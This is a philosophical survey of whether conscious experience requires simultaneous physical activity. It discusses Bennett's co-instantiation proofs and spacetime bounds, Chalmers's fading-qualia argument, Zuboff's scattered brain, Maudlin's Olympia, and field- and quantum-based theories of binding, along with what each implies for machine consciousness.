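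A supporter could reply that being together in one experience is different from seeming to happen at the same time, and that labeling two things "together" can't put them into one experience. The distinction is fair, but it means only that phenomenal unity needs a counterpart in processing. That counterpart could be something other than simultaneity, such as both contents being available to the same system for controlling behavior.

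Structural coherence gives us a reason to look for a counterpart to unity, but it doesn't specify the counterpart, which may be difficult to find. If Bayne and Chalmers are right that Sperling's subjects had a unified experience of the whole grid, unity in experience can't correspond to joint availability for report. It might correspond to each row being available separately to the same person, but that relation seems rather weak as an explanation of why the rows are experienced together.

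### Is having an experience like sitting or like running?

Treanor (2018), in *The Whence and Whither of Experience*, makes an argument that seems to help supporters of the requirement. He distinguishes processes that occur "throughout" time from processes that occur "over" time. Sitting occurs throughout time, because someone who sits in a chair from nine to ten is sitting at every instant in between. Sailing around the world in a year occurs over time, because each day contains only part of the voyage. Running also occurs over time, because a runner doesn't do enough in a single instant to count as running.

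Treanor thinks we naturally assume that an experience, like sitting, goes on at every moment of its duration. If you feel the warmth of a radiator for five seconds, you seem to feel it at every point in that time. Philosophers often make the same assumption when they measure a pleasure by its intensity and duration, as if it could be divided into ever shorter pleasures.

He then shows that this assumption conflicts with the idea that an experience is a physical process. Suppose the experience of seeing orange is identical to a series of five different events in the brain. Imagine a world exactly like ours that ends after the first event. If experiences occur throughout time, someone in that world has had a short experience of orange. But the process never took place, because four of its five events didn't happen. Since the experience can exist without the process, the two can't be the same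 thing.

Treanor takes this further by imagining a world that lasts for one attosecond, a billionth of a billionth of a second, and is an exact copy of an attosecond of our world. If experiences occur throughout time, that world contains experiences but no neural processes, because nothing that neuroscientists would count as a neural process happens so quickly. Experience then wouldn't depend on neural processes at all.

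One response is to keep the ordinary view of experience and look for a physical basis that is complete at every instant, which would suit a supporter of co-instantiation. Dainton defends the general approach of questioning the science when it conflicts with solid evidence from our experience.

Treanor prefers to give up the ordinary view. He proposes that the warmth we experience lasts throughout the five seconds, but that our experiencing of it may not. An experience of orange might be a process that takes place over one period and represents orange as present throughout the same period or a different one. This means giving up what the philosopher Izchak Miller called the principle of presentational concurrence, that presenting something in experience takes exactly as long as the thing seems to last.

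To support this choice, Treanor argues that experiences can't be arbitrarily short. He asks us to imagine that what someone hears alternates every trillionth of a second between a foghorn and the steady tone of a heart monitor. The person doesn't seem likely to notice a rapid alternation, but they also wouldn't hear only one of the sounds, a blend of both, or silence. Treanor concludes that such brief experiences are impossible. But on the ordinary view, hearing a foghorn for a second includes hearing it for half a second, a quarter of a second, and so on without limit, so there could be no minimum.

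This thought experiment is less convincing than the argument about processes. Noticing a sound takes time, so it isn't surprising that we can't say what someone would notice about one that lasted a trillionth of a second. Treanor replies that none of the possible answers makes sense, so the problem isn't ignorance. Still, we have had no chance to test our intuitions about such short times.

The argument about processes doesn't establish co-instantiation either, since it shows only what would follow if experiences occurred throughout time. People believe they do because warmth seems present from moment to moment. But it would seem the same if the experience were a process that represented the warmth as continuous. Treanor notes that we can't tell from introspection alone whether the continuity belongs to the experience or to what we experience.

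### Which bridging principles survive

We should reject the principle that a physical substrate must share the properties of the experience it supports. Time might still be an exception, as Mellor thought. But his argument concerns the order in which people perceive events, and it doesn't require all the ingredients of an experience to exist at one instant. Supporters of that requirement would need to show that an experience exists in full at every instant of its duration, which nobody has done.

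A version that requires the ingredients to fall within a short time window describes human beings better. Experiments on postdiction suggest windows of tens of milliseconds to almost half a second. But these figures reflect how human brains work, and they don't show that a slower being couldn't be conscious.

The principle of a joint physical basis still holds. When two contents belong to one experience, something must connect the activity behind them. Structural coherence also remains plausible and supports a claim about the amount of information. If a person can have a thousand different experiences, and each difference depends on a physical difference, the substrate must have at least a thousand different states. The fourth premise of the argument for the simultaneity requirement is therefore reasonable when applied to the amount of information and, in a weaker form, to its unity. Applying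 it to timing requires further support from physics or from a theory of consciousness.

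## Could a system that works one step at a time be conscious?

A serial computer carries out one operation at a time. If an experience needs many things to be active at the same instant, such a machine can't have one, even if it copies a human brain perfectly. Michael Timothy Bennett, a researcher at the Australian National University, has proved a precise version of this claim, but his proof doesn't settle whether consciousness needs simultaneous activity. The proof also doesn't apply if the values in the machine's memory count as part of the experience, because those can all be present together. The main opposing argument is a thought experiment in which a person is gradually turned into a serial machine. This makes it hard to believe that timing alone could remove consciousness, although someone who thinks consciousness needs simultaneous activity can resist the argument.

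### At some time or at one time

At a party, every guest may go into the kitchen at some time, although there is no time when every guest is in the kitchen. The two halves of that sentence use the same ideas in a different order. In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, Bennett applies this difference to experience. He treats a moment of experience as a set of ingredients, each of which is a physical fact that is true or false at any step in time. He then defines two ways in which the ingredients can fall within a window of several steps:

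- **Occurrence:** for every ingredient, there is a step in the window at which it is true.
- **Co-instantiation:** there is a step in the window at which every ingredient is true.

Occurrence requires that for every ingredient p there is a step u at which p is present (∀p ∃u), while co-instantiation requires that there is a single step u at which every ingredient p is present (∃u ∀p). The definitions differ only in the order of "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃).

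Co-instantiation guarantees occurrence, but occurrence doesn't guarantee co-instantiation. Bennett proves the second claim with a system that has three possible states, a, b and c. Ingredient p is true in states a and c, and ingredient q is true in states b and c, so both can be true at once. But if the system goes from a to b during a window of two steps, p is true only at the first step and q only at the second, so both occur in the window without being co-instantiated.

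The gap is easy to miss because we usually describe minds in broad terms. Bennett's wider framework, Stack Theory, describes a system at several levels of detail. A higher level has its own clock, which ticks only when the system's state changes at that level, so one tick can cover any number of physical steps. In a brain emulation that updates one neuron at a time, one moment of simulated brain activity covers billions of separate calculations.

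Bennett describes two possible requirements for a system to have a moment of experience. Chord requires all the physical ingredients of that moment to be present together at some step in the window. Arpeggio requires each ingredient to be present at some step in the window, but they don't always have to be present at the same step. The first version of the paper called these requirements StrongSync and WeakSync.

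The proof shows that Chord requires more than Arpeggio, but not which of them is true of consciousness. Bennett adopts Chord as a working hypothesis because of brain studies that link consciousness to coordinated activity, and he accepts that further evidence could overturn it.

Chord also requires only a brief overlap. In a window of 100 milliseconds, it is satisfied if all the ingredients are true together for a single microsecond, even if they are never all true together during the rest of the window. Someone who thinks that the street, the noise and the cold glass are present throughout a moment might want their physical ingredients to be true at every step. For that stricter condition, the order of the quantifiers makes no difference, because if each ingredient is true at every step, all of them are true together at every step.

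### One contributor at a time

Suppose the experience at the window has three contributors, one each for the street, the traffic noise and the cold glass. A serial machine activates them one at a time and stores each result in a separate memory cell.

| Step | Active contributor | Values in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Street | Street |
| 2 | Noise | Street, noise |
| 3 | Cold | Street, noise, cold |

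Each contributor is active within the three steps, but no two are ever active together. Bennett generalizes this with a measure he calls concurrency capacity, the largest number of contributors a machine can have active at one step. He proves that if an experience needs n contributors active together and the machine's capacity is less than n, co-instantiation never holds, however long the window is. Occurrence still holds in any window where every contributor is active at some step. So under Chord the machine in the table can't have the experience in the window, while under Arpeggio it might.

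The last column of the table shows the opposite result. If the ingredients are the values in memory, all three are present at step 3. Bennett's paper recognizes the general principle that ingredients occurring at different steps are also co-instantiated if each one, once it occurs, persists until the window ends. All of them are then true when the last one arrives. So the same machine fails Chord if experience depends on activity, but can pass if it depends on stored states.

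The capacity theorem excludes serial machines because it defines the ingredients as activity. The rest of Bennett's framework doesn't require that definition. In a second paper, *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (2026), he says that the full physical state of a brain could include its spikes, the voltages across its cell membranes and the states of its synapses (the connections between neurons). Synapses can keep the same strength for days. If they can help ground an experience while no signal is crossing them, it isn't clear why a memory cell couldn't do the same.

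Standard accounts of computation also count stored values as part of a system's state. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) includes in the machine's overall state both the condition of the part that reads and writes and the symbol on every square of the tape. The machine changes only one square at a time, but every square is part of its complete state at each step.

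Another of Bennett's theorems supports the same conclusion. It shows how to translate any high-level description of a system into a set of physical ingredients that are all true together in exactly the states where the description is true. So if a simulated brain is in a certain state at some instant, all the physical ingredients of that state are true at that instant. An emulation that keeps the old values until it has finished computing the new ones reaches such an instant at the end of every pass.

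Supporters of the requirement can reasonably reply that a stored value does nothing until the machine reads it. Derek Shiller, a philosopher at the research organization Rethink Priorities, has asked what would happen to an experience if someone paused the computation midway for 1,000 years. Every stored value would be present throughout the pause, but nothing would be happening. Chord states only a necessary condition, so it doesn't imply that the machine would be conscious while paused. But the case suggests that the mere presence of stored values can't explain much about experience.

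A supporter could therefore require the ingredients to act on one another as well as be present together. Bennett does this, describing a conscious system as one in which each ingredient simultaneously acts on the others. Brains would fail this test too if it were taken literally, because a signal takes several milliseconds to travel between distant neurons. If mutual influence within a short window is enough, a fast serial machine might qualify. Each value in its memory can affect the new values of the others during one update, and those values can affect it in turn during the next.

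Bennett accepts that real computers aren't perfectly serial, and says the practical question is which physical scale of parallel activity matters. A chip with ten thousand arithmetic units working at once would have enough capacity for an experience that needed a thousand contributors, but not for one that needed a billion. Nobody has worked out how many contributors any human experience needs, so Chord rules out an idealized serial computer more clearly than a real one.

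Bennett proposes testing the requirement by building two systems that behave identically but have different capacities. For each, researchers would measure the shortest window in which every ingredient occurs and the shortest window in which all of them are true together. For the activity in the table, the first would be three steps and the second infinite. For the stored values, both would be one step. Engineers could measure these differences, but both systems would describe their experience in the same words, so the test couldn't show which measurement matters for experience. Bennett suggests treating machines with a large gap between the two measurements as especially uncertain cases and being cautious about deploying them.

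### How large could a conscious system be?

*Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* adds another assumption to Chord, which is that the places in a system that contribute to a moment must be able to exchange signals during that moment. Since signals take time to travel, this limits the size of the system. Bennett's formula is

D ≤ κvθ

where

- D is the greatest distance between any two contributing places,
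- v is the highest speed at which signals can travel between them,
- θ (theta) is the length of the window, and
- κ (kappa) is a number that depends on which places must exchange signals directly.

If two places must exchange signals, a round trip between them has to fit inside θ. At least one direction then takes no more than θ/2, so the places can be no more than vθ/2 apart. If every place must exchange signals with every other, the whole system has the same limit, and κ is ½. If every place exchanges signals only with a central hub, a route between two places has two such links, so κ is 1. In general, κ is half the largest number of links separating any two places.

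Bennett's example uses a window of 20 milliseconds and signals that travel at 10 meters per second. With a hub, the system can be up to 20 centimeters across. If every place has to communicate with every other, the limit is 10 centimeters. A human brain is about 17 centimeters long, so it would fit only within the limit for a system with a hub. Tononi considers a window of 100 milliseconds possible, which would make both limits five times as large.

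The limit also depends heavily on κ. For example, if eleven places in a line each exchange signals only with their neighbors, there are ten links from one end to the other, so κ is 5 and the line in Bennett's example can be a meter long. With more places, it could be as long as we like. Many people would doubt that such a line could have one experience, since its two ends can't exchange signals within a single window. But then the size of a mind is limited by the assumption about which parts must communicate with each other, which Bennett's formula takes as an input.

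Bennett concludes that an ant colony isn't conscious in the sense that Chord requires, although individual ants might be. A colony solves problems through the movements of ants that meet and separate, and it has no lasting network of fast connections. If ants carry information at 5 centimeters per second and the window lasts 200 milliseconds, then with a hub, only a patch of the colony 1 centimeter across could take part in one moment.

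The bound is much less restrictive for computers. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second. With a hub and a window of 20 milliseconds, a network could be 4,000 kilometers across, ignoring delays in its equipment. A supporter might answer that a computer works much faster than a brain and should have a much shorter window. With a window of a billionth of a second, the limit would be 20 centimeters, the same as in Bennett's example, where signals are much slower. We have some evidence about the windows of human perception but none about the window a conscious computer would have, if one is possible.

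Bennett says that contemporary computers can't host consciousness because, in his view, their architecture doesn't support co-instantiation or the right kind of two-way exchange. The size limit alone doesn't lead to that conclusion. He also applies the limit to proposals for joining a human brain to an AI system. He thinks that if the connection were too slow, the result would be two minds taking turns, which he calls "a bigger committee".

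The bound fails if consciousness doesn't require co-instantiation, or if it doesn't require the exchange of signals within a moment. Bennett suggests looking for windows of time in which every ingredient of a moment occurs, but never all at once. A measurable sign of unity in those windows, such as a person's report, would count against Chord. A supporter could always reply that the researchers had chosen the wrong sign or ingredients. Still, few other versions of the requirement come with a description of what evidence would count against them.

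### Turning a person into a serial machine

Many functionalists would reject Chord because they think consciousness depends on a system's pattern of cause and effect, whatever the system is made of. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends a version of this view called organizational invariance, which holds that two systems have exactly the same kind of experience if they have the same functional organization, described in enough detail to determine how they would behave. To specify a functional organization, we list a system's components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the earlier states of the others and on outside inputs.

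Chalmers's argument begins with a person at a noisy basketball game, enjoying the bright red and yellow uniforms. Surgeons replace the person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to every signal as the original neuron would have, until only chips remain. The person's behavior never changes, because the system's organization stays the same. If the final silicon system has no experience, then experience must either vanish suddenly at some point or fade during the replacement.

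If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience. Chalmers thinks this would require a kind of break in the laws of nature that we don't find anywhere else. If experience faded, someone partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might experience only a dull pink while insisting that the uniforms he saw were bright red. Joe would be rational, attentive and functioning well, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience doesn't fade.

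In a second version, surgeons leave a small part of the brain in place and install a silicon copy beside it, with a switch to choose which one is in control. If the two circuits produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth could make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. But the person's organization would stay the same, so they would never notice a change or report one. Chalmers considers this even less plausible than Joe's situation.

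These versions replace neurons with chips that still work in parallel. Chalmers then imagines a serial version, which starts with tiny people who each do the job of one neuron. Each person gradually takes on more neurons, keeping a written record of each one's state, until one person does all the work by moving from record to record. Chalmers says the system will still have experiences if the original causal organization survives, even among marks on paper. Those experiences would belong to the whole system, not to the person inside it.

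This case challenges Chord in particular. Suppose an experience needs a hundred workers to act at the same time. Once two of them merge their jobs, only ninety-nine can act at once, and Chord implies that the full experience is no longer possible. Perhaps all experience ends there, which would be the sudden disappearance that Chalmers finds bizarre. Or the experience may lose one ingredient with each merger, until the system experiences at most one thing while still describing a whole basketball game, which would make it even more mistaken than Joe.

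The best way to resist this argument is to deny that the mergers preserve the organization. When a hundred workers act together, the system goes straight from one overall state to the next. When one worker updates the records one at a time, the system passes through many intermediate states in which some records are new and others are old. The two systems match only if we ignore those intermediate states and treat a whole pass through the records as one step. Chord's supporters dispute that we may ignore them.

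Chalmers concedes that his switching argument doesn't cover differences in speed, since a circuit that runs much slower than the rest of a brain can't take the place of one of its parts. He replies that we could slow the whole brain down to match, and that it would be arbitrary if a change of speed altered experience when nothing else could. It wouldn't seem arbitrary to someone who already had a good reason to think experience depends on timing. Someone who thinks speed matters but has no such reason has to accept that a person's experience could fade without affecting anything the person thinks or says.

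That may be slightly easier to accept than Chalmers suggests. In the virtual reality experiment on color, many people failed to notice when most of a scene turned gray, so a rational person can be wrong about how rich their experience is. But those people were mostly mistaken about areas they weren't attending to, while Joe is looking straight at the uniforms.

Other critics doubt that anyone could carry out the first replacement. According to Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that what a neuron does is too closely tied to what it is made of. A replacement would have to respond to a changing variety of chemicals in ways that depend on its own history, and keep altering its connections. Cao thinks the laws of nature, and not only our lack of skill, may prevent other materials from doing this. Chalmers can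 answer that his principle concerns only systems that do share the brain's organization, but this makes the principle less informative about computers. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that organizational invariance could be true even if only systems made of neurons and similar cells could be conscious.

### The scattered brain

If a brain's work can be divided up and done in turn, how far apart could its pieces be? Zuboff pursues this question until the answer becomes absurd in *The Story of a Brain*, a philosophical tale published in 1981. In the story, scientists keep a dying man's brain in a bath and give it pleasant experiences by stimulating its neurons. One night a drunken watchman accidentally splits the brain in two.

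The scientists first plan to connect the halves with wires. One of them, Cassander, worries that the halves may need to be next to each other, but his colleagues ask how either half could tell the difference. They give up on the wires only because the signals would arrive slightly late and garble the pattern, and radio would have the same problem. So they decide to give each half a device that plays back exactly the signals it would have received from the other.

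The two halves no longer affect each other. Cassander objects that the scientists have now abandoned causal connection as well, but they dismiss this objection too. Soon they see no need to run the halves at the same time. One laboratory could play its half of an experience today, and another across town could play the other half tomorrow.

A thousand years later, each neuron has its own bath and its own attendant, and billions of people across the galaxy take part. Then an attendant called Spoilar realizes that if identical neurons are interchangeable and their positions don't matter, one neuron of each kind could serve for every experience. If timing doesn't matter either, each would need to fire only once. Neurons of every kind are already firing in everybody's head, so every possible experience must already be happening. Spoilar would then have no reason to trust his own experiences,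 including those that taught him about neurons, which are his evidence for the theory.

At some point the scientists must have given up something that experience needs. It may have been timing, and the story is a problem for anyone who thinks the right events only have to happen at some time or other. But the scientists dropped simultaneity only after they had cut the causal connection between the halves, and the cut looks like the more serious mistake. Once neither half affected the other, it was hard to see why it should matter when each one ran. If the halves had still been exchanging signals, the scientists couldn't have run them on different days without changing what each half did.

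A serial computer keeps the causal connections that the scattered brain has lost. The value it computes for one simulated neuron affects the values it later computes for others. A supporter of Arpeggio can therefore agree that the scattered brain has no unified experience, and require events to be causally connected as well as to occur within a window of time. This requirement fits the principle of a joint physical basis, which doesn't require everything to happen at one instant.

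### A machine that replays its answers

The philosopher Tim Maudlin questions whether running a program could ever be enough for experience. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that three claims can't all be true:

1. A system's experience during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.
2. For any given experience, there is a program that would produce it in any machine that ran the program on the right input.
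3. Nothing can have that experience unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.

The second and third claims together make up what Maudlin calls a computational theory of consciousness. He supports the first claim partly by appeal to unity. A pain consists entirely in someone's feeling it, and the feeling is a single event, so Maudlin thinks its physical basis must also be connected, presumably by cause and effect. An object that has no effect on the system during the pain would then make no difference to the pain.

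Maudlin illustrates the conflict with a machine called Olympia. Its builders take a program that supposedly produces an experience, record one run of it, and build a much simpler device that goes through the same changes. *Re: Implementation*, a mailing-list post about the argument, gives a small example in which a computer has two memory locations, the first holding 0 and the second 1. Over five moments, the computer visits the first location once, then the second twice, changing it to 0, and then the first twice more, changing it to 1.

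Olympia has a row of five water troughs, one for each moment. An empty trough stands for 0 and a full one for 1. Pipes join the first, fourth and fifth troughs, because they stand for the first memory location, and another pipe joins the second and third. A mechanism moves along the row, draining the second trough and filling the fourth. Olympia produces the same sequence of values as the computer, but only because someone worked them out in advance, so it seems to replay a computation without performing one. If both locations had started at 1, the computer would have changed the first to 0, while Olympia would still have set it to 1.

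Maudlin then adds backup machines called Klaras. If any trough were in an unexpected state, a Klara would take over and complete the run correctly. The system would now give the right answer for any input, so it seems to be running the program after all. But when the input is the expected one, no Klara moves. According to *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, Maudlin also imagines Klaras that are blocked or have rusty parts, so they couldn't work even if needed.

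If running the program produces experience, adding the Klaras should make the system conscious, and blocking them should make it unconscious again. But its activity is the same in every case, so its experience should also be the same if experience depends only on activity. Maudlin accepts that it does and concludes that no acceptable computational theory of consciousness is possible.

Defenders of such theories object to Maudlin's argument in different ways. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that Olympia isn't computing, because in a real computation the input actively causes what the machine does. *Conscious Computations* argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for working out a function with the actual computations. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, suggests that whether a system is computing depends on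 changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the work. Idle extra machinery would then be irrelevant to computation as well as to consciousness.

One can also reject Maudlin's first claim, as Tononi does when he says that inactive neurons help determine what an experience is like. Klein offers some support for Maudlin by pointing out that anesthetics presumably work by stopping activity that would otherwise have happened, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. That is plausible, but a typical anesthetic affects so many neurons that it would be hard to separate the two effects.

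Olympia works one step at a time, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The builders could record a parallel computer and replay many changes at once, and the Klaras would raise the same problem. So the case doesn't support the idea that experience needs simultaneous activity.

Maudlin's argument bears on whether stored values can ground an experience. His first claim concerns activity throughout a period, and over several steps the machine reads its stored values and acts on them. So even if only activity matters, a memory cell that is untouched at one moment is not as irrelevant as an idle Klara, which the machine never uses during the run. The stored values look irrelevant only if we consider a single instant, and Maudlin's first claim gives us no reason to do that.

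### What kind of objection is this?

Campero and colleagues distinguish objections to computational theories of consciousness from objections to conscious computers, which people often conflate. They classify fourteen objections by level and by force. The levels follow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. Level 1 concerns which outputs a system produces for each input, level 2 concerns the procedure it uses, and level 3 concerns its physical structure. In terms of force, an objection of degree 1 challenges the computational theory but leaves digital consciousness open. An objection of degree 2 would make digital consciousness unlikely in practice, and one of degree 3 would make it impossible.

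Campero and colleagues place the claim that consciousness requires parallel processing at level 2, degree 1. A serial machine can produce the same outputs as a parallel one but can't use the same method, and consciousness might depend on the method. Even then, the parallel computers that run today's AI models could still be conscious. They put the claim that physical time matters in the same category. Computational theories usually include the number of steps but not how long each one takes, though someone could add timing to such a theory without giving up its main idea. They place Maudlin's problem at level 3, degree 1, because it concerns physical activity but doesn't directly rule out conscious computers.

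The classification predates Bennett's papers, so it doesn't cover them. Chord fits best at level 2. If it is true, a strictly serial machine cannot have any experience that needs two or more contributors to be active together. For digital computers in general, Chord is only degree 1, because engineers could in principle meet the requirement by adding processors. It would be degree 2 if the number of contributors is so large that no practical machine could activate them all at once. Bennett's stronger claim, that the ingredients must also act on one another in the right way, is closer to level 3.

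Campero and colleagues give degree 3 to objections based on the unity of experience. In one of these, Nick Bostrom imagines slowly inserting insulation along every wire of a computer until it becomes two separate computers running the same program. A computational theory seems to imply that one experience has become two, although the pattern of computation hasn't changed. Bostrom argues that similar changes could produce a fraction of an experience. The difficulty is about where one physical thing ends and another begins, and synchronizing the two halves wouldn't remove it.

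Gómez-Emilsson's version of the requirement belongs with these objections, since he regards interacting parts as no more unified than meshed gears. Adding processors to a digital computer, or making them all switch at the same instant, wouldn't satisfy him, because the machine would still be made of interacting parts.

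## Do fields or quantum states hold information together in a way neurons do not?

If interacting parts never add up to one thing, a conscious brain must contain something else. Supporters of the simultaneity requirement have proposed two candidates, the electromagnetic field that neurons produce and quantum states that span many particles. Some argue that we must look for something like this because classical physics, which includes relativity but not quantum theory, can't account for an experience of several things at once. That argument assumes much of what it needs to prove. Fields don't combine information instantly either, because changes in a field take time to spread. Some quantum states are wholes in a sense that a network of neurons isn't, but nobody has shown that experience depends on one or convincingly explained where such a whole would end.

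### Two routes, both closed

*How Quantum is Life?* argues that classical physics cannot explain a complex experience, whether the physical basis of that experience is spread over time or exists all at once. The essay appeared in 2025 on the website of FQxI, an institute that supports research on foundational questions in physics.

On the first route, neurons fire one after another and each adds a little information to the experience. The essay's objection is that classical laws are Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends only on the present state. An event from two minutes ago can affect the present only through the moments in between. No classical law defines something in the present by several separate past states, but according to the essay, the experience would need such a law.

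On the second route, the neurons fire simultaneously. But in classical physics, things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and every influence takes time to travel, so neurons in different places can't combine their information at a single instant. The essay concludes that classical physics can't explain complex experiences in humans or produce them in digital computers. Quantum laws also depend only on the present state, so they don't help with the first route, but the essay suggests they might make the second possible.

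The essay cites Aneil Mallavarapu, a biochemist turned investor who makes a related argument. According to Metacast's *Aneil Mallavarapu* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, his case against conscious AI rests partly on a "Simultaneity Problem" involving non-locality and memorylessness, which seem to match the two routes. He also considers most mainstream theories of consciousness incompatible with the laws of nature, according to Meetup's *Why AI can't be conscious*, an announcement of one of his talks.

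### Traces, coins and instant messages

Even under memoryless laws, the present can contain plenty of information about the past, as when a beach has a footprint in it. Suppose three neurons fire 5 milliseconds apart. By the time the third fires, the first has stopped, but its signal may still be raising the voltage of a neighboring cell. The brain's state at that instant can therefore carry traces of all three.

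A supporter could fairly answer that the traces are in different places, which returns to the second route. But if an experience is a process, like a football match, the first route may not need traces at all. Markovian laws are an obstacle only if an experience has to exist in full at one instant, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

The second route treats two demands as one, a joint state and an instant exchange of information. If an experience needs only a joint state, classical physics can supply one of any size. Two coins on a table, one showing heads and the other tails, have a joint state at this moment although neither is affecting the other. Quantum physics can't supply an instant exchange of information either, because measuring one of two linked particles never changes the odds of any result seen by someone measuring the other. Nobody can therefore use the link to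 send a message. Physicists call this the no-communication theorem, and the FQxI essay acknowledges it as a challenge.

The remaining intuition is that the state of two coins is only a list of separate facts, whereas an experience is one thing. That may be right, but it concerns what counts as a single thing, which the speed of signals doesn't determine.

### Whose "same time"?

Relativity is a problem for any view that requires exact simultaneity. If lightning strikes ahead of you and behind you at the same time for you, someone moving forward past you will find that the strike ahead came first. Nautilus' *Consciousness Is In Your Head. I Consulted Einstein* (2023) explains that events can be simultaneous for every observer only if they happen in the same place.

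At everyday speeds the effect is tiny. If two events a distance d apart are simultaneous for you, someone moving at speed v along the line between them finds them separated in time by about vd/c², where c is the speed of light. For events at opposite ends of a 17-centimeter brain and a person walking past at 1.5 meters per second, the difference is about 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> seconds.

Even so, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) point out in *Don’t forget the boundary problem!* that if simultaneity has to be exact, other people's experiences would not be bound together from your frame of reference, which would unexpectedly prove solipsism. Even your own experiences might not be bound together, because parts of your brain are always moving slightly relative to one another. A supporter could choose one frame, such as the skull's, but would have to explain why nature gives it a special role.

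Requiring only that the ingredients occur within a short time window avoids most of this problem. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so a discrepancy of a few billionths of a billionth of a second makes no practical difference. Relativity therefore counts against co-instantiation across a whole brain but hardly affects this weaker claim. Its supporters would still have to explain how close together in time the ingredients must be and why.

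### The field around the neurons

The molecular geneticist Johnjoe McFadden thinks consciousness is information in the brain's electromagnetic field. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (2020), he distinguishes integrating information in time from integrating it in space. An AND gate, a basic part of a computer chip, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The output depends on both inputs, but by the time it appears, the inputs may have changed. By the time a program recognizes Jennifer Aniston's face in a photograph, its first gates may already be processing the next one. McFadden argues that no physical state then holds the integrated information, and that the same is true of neurons passing signals along a chain.

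A field seems to differ from neurons because its strength at any point combines the influence of all the electric charges nearby. McFadden compares this to a Wi-Fi signal that a thousand people can pick up in a thousand different places. He also says that a magnet's field "instantly" computes the arrangement of iron filings around it, which a computer would need many steps to work out.

A magnet's field seems to act everywhere at once only because it settled before anyone scattered the iron filings. When charges move, the change in the field spreads no faster than light, which takes about 0.6 nanoseconds to cross a brain. That is roughly 30 million times faster than a nerve signal traveling at 10 meters per second, but it is not instantaneous. Maxwell's equations, which govern these fields, are among the classical laws that, according to the FQxI essay, can't hold information together.

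The field at one point also contains very little information. Six numbers describe it, three for the electric part and three for the magnetic part, and many different arrangements of charges would give the same six. McFadden says the single output of an AND gate can't encode both inputs, and a similar objection applies to the field at one point. A phone can receive a whole film because it samples the signal over two hours. To find the details of a scene at one instant, we would have to look at many points in the field and again explain what joins the information at those points.

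McFadden estimates that one neuron's disturbance of the brain's electromagnetic field reaches only about 80 micrometers, a region containing at most about 200 neurons. Larger patterns need many neurons to fire in step because, according to *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, waves from neurons that fire out of step tend to cancel out. McFadden therefore predicts that consciousness should go with synchronized firing. He also cites evidence that voltage changes of less than 1 millivolt can influence whether a neuron fires. The field may therefore affect brain activity, but that would not show that it unifies experience.

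### Are waves real wholes?

The neuroscientist Michael Wiest thinks no classical field can solve the problem. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), he argues that local interactions completely determine what any classical system does. Someone who tracked every molecule of air in a tornado would never need to mention the tornado. He concludes that the tornado has no effects as a whole, and that a classical pattern in the brain would have none either.

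Wiest quotes an opposing view from Tegmark, who says he sees no binding problem and compares thoughts to waves. We can describe a guitar string by giving the height of every point along it. We can also write its shape as a sum of waves:

y(x) = a<sub>1</sub> sin(πx/L) + a<sub>2</sub> sin(2πx/L) + …

Here x is the position along the string and L is its length. Each number a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on describes a wave that runs along the entire string. So something spread out in one description is a single number in the other. Tegmark thinks "a simple change of variables" is all we need.

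Wiest replies that the waves are optional because the local description is always available. But the wave numbers contain exactly the same information, so the local description is optional too. Nor does it follow that the tornado is powerless, since it can still flatten a barn through the molecules that make it up. If an experience is a pattern of brain activity, it has whatever effects that pattern has. Wiest's stronger point is that classical physics doesn't tell us which patterns count as things in their own right.

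In *The Physics of Consciousness*, the quantum physicist Vedral doubts that quantum theory has a special advantage here. He thinks any classical field could be as spread out as consciousness might require. This is a reply to people who turn to quantum physics only because an experience seems to have no precise location, but not to Wiest, who wants a whole that can't be replaced by a description of what is at each location.

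### Where does one subject end?

Even if a field is a single thing, it may be too large to explain why each person's experience is separate. The electromagnetic field extends beyond the skull, weakening with distance but never completely disappearing. If being part of one field were enough to unite experiences, yours would merge with everyone else's. The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg set out this "boundary problem" in detail in 1998.

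Gómez-Emilsson and Percy divide the boundary problem into five questions. Why does an experience seem to have a sharp edge? Why are we not smaller subjects, such as parts of a brain? Why are we not larger ones, such as a choir singing in time? What keeps one person's experience private from another's? How does a subject last from one moment to the next? Theories based on cause and effect face these questions too, because causes extend beyond the brain.

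A theorist could count only the parts of the field above a certain strength. McFadden sets the threshold at the strength needed to influence a neuron's firing, which can be measured. But a neuron on the verge of firing responds to a much weaker field than one at rest, so the boundary of the mind would be in different places for different neurons.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for a boundary in topology, the study of features that survive stretching and bending. Twisting a long balloon divides it into separate compartments, and they suggest that a field could likewise close up into pockets, each with its own experience. Physicists have produced knotted patterns in beams of light, and the brain's field is complicated enough that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think pockets might form there too. The proposal avoids the problem with relativity because observers in relative motion would disagree about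 exact distances and times but agree about which regions were connected.

There could be billions of these pockets, most of them brief and very simple. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that we identify with the one that encloses activity from the brain's short-term memory. It might be several centimeters across, last a few milliseconds, and may have a hard boundary only when we include its extent in time. So this theory, from two prominent supporters of phenomenal binding, doesn't require everything to be present at one instant.

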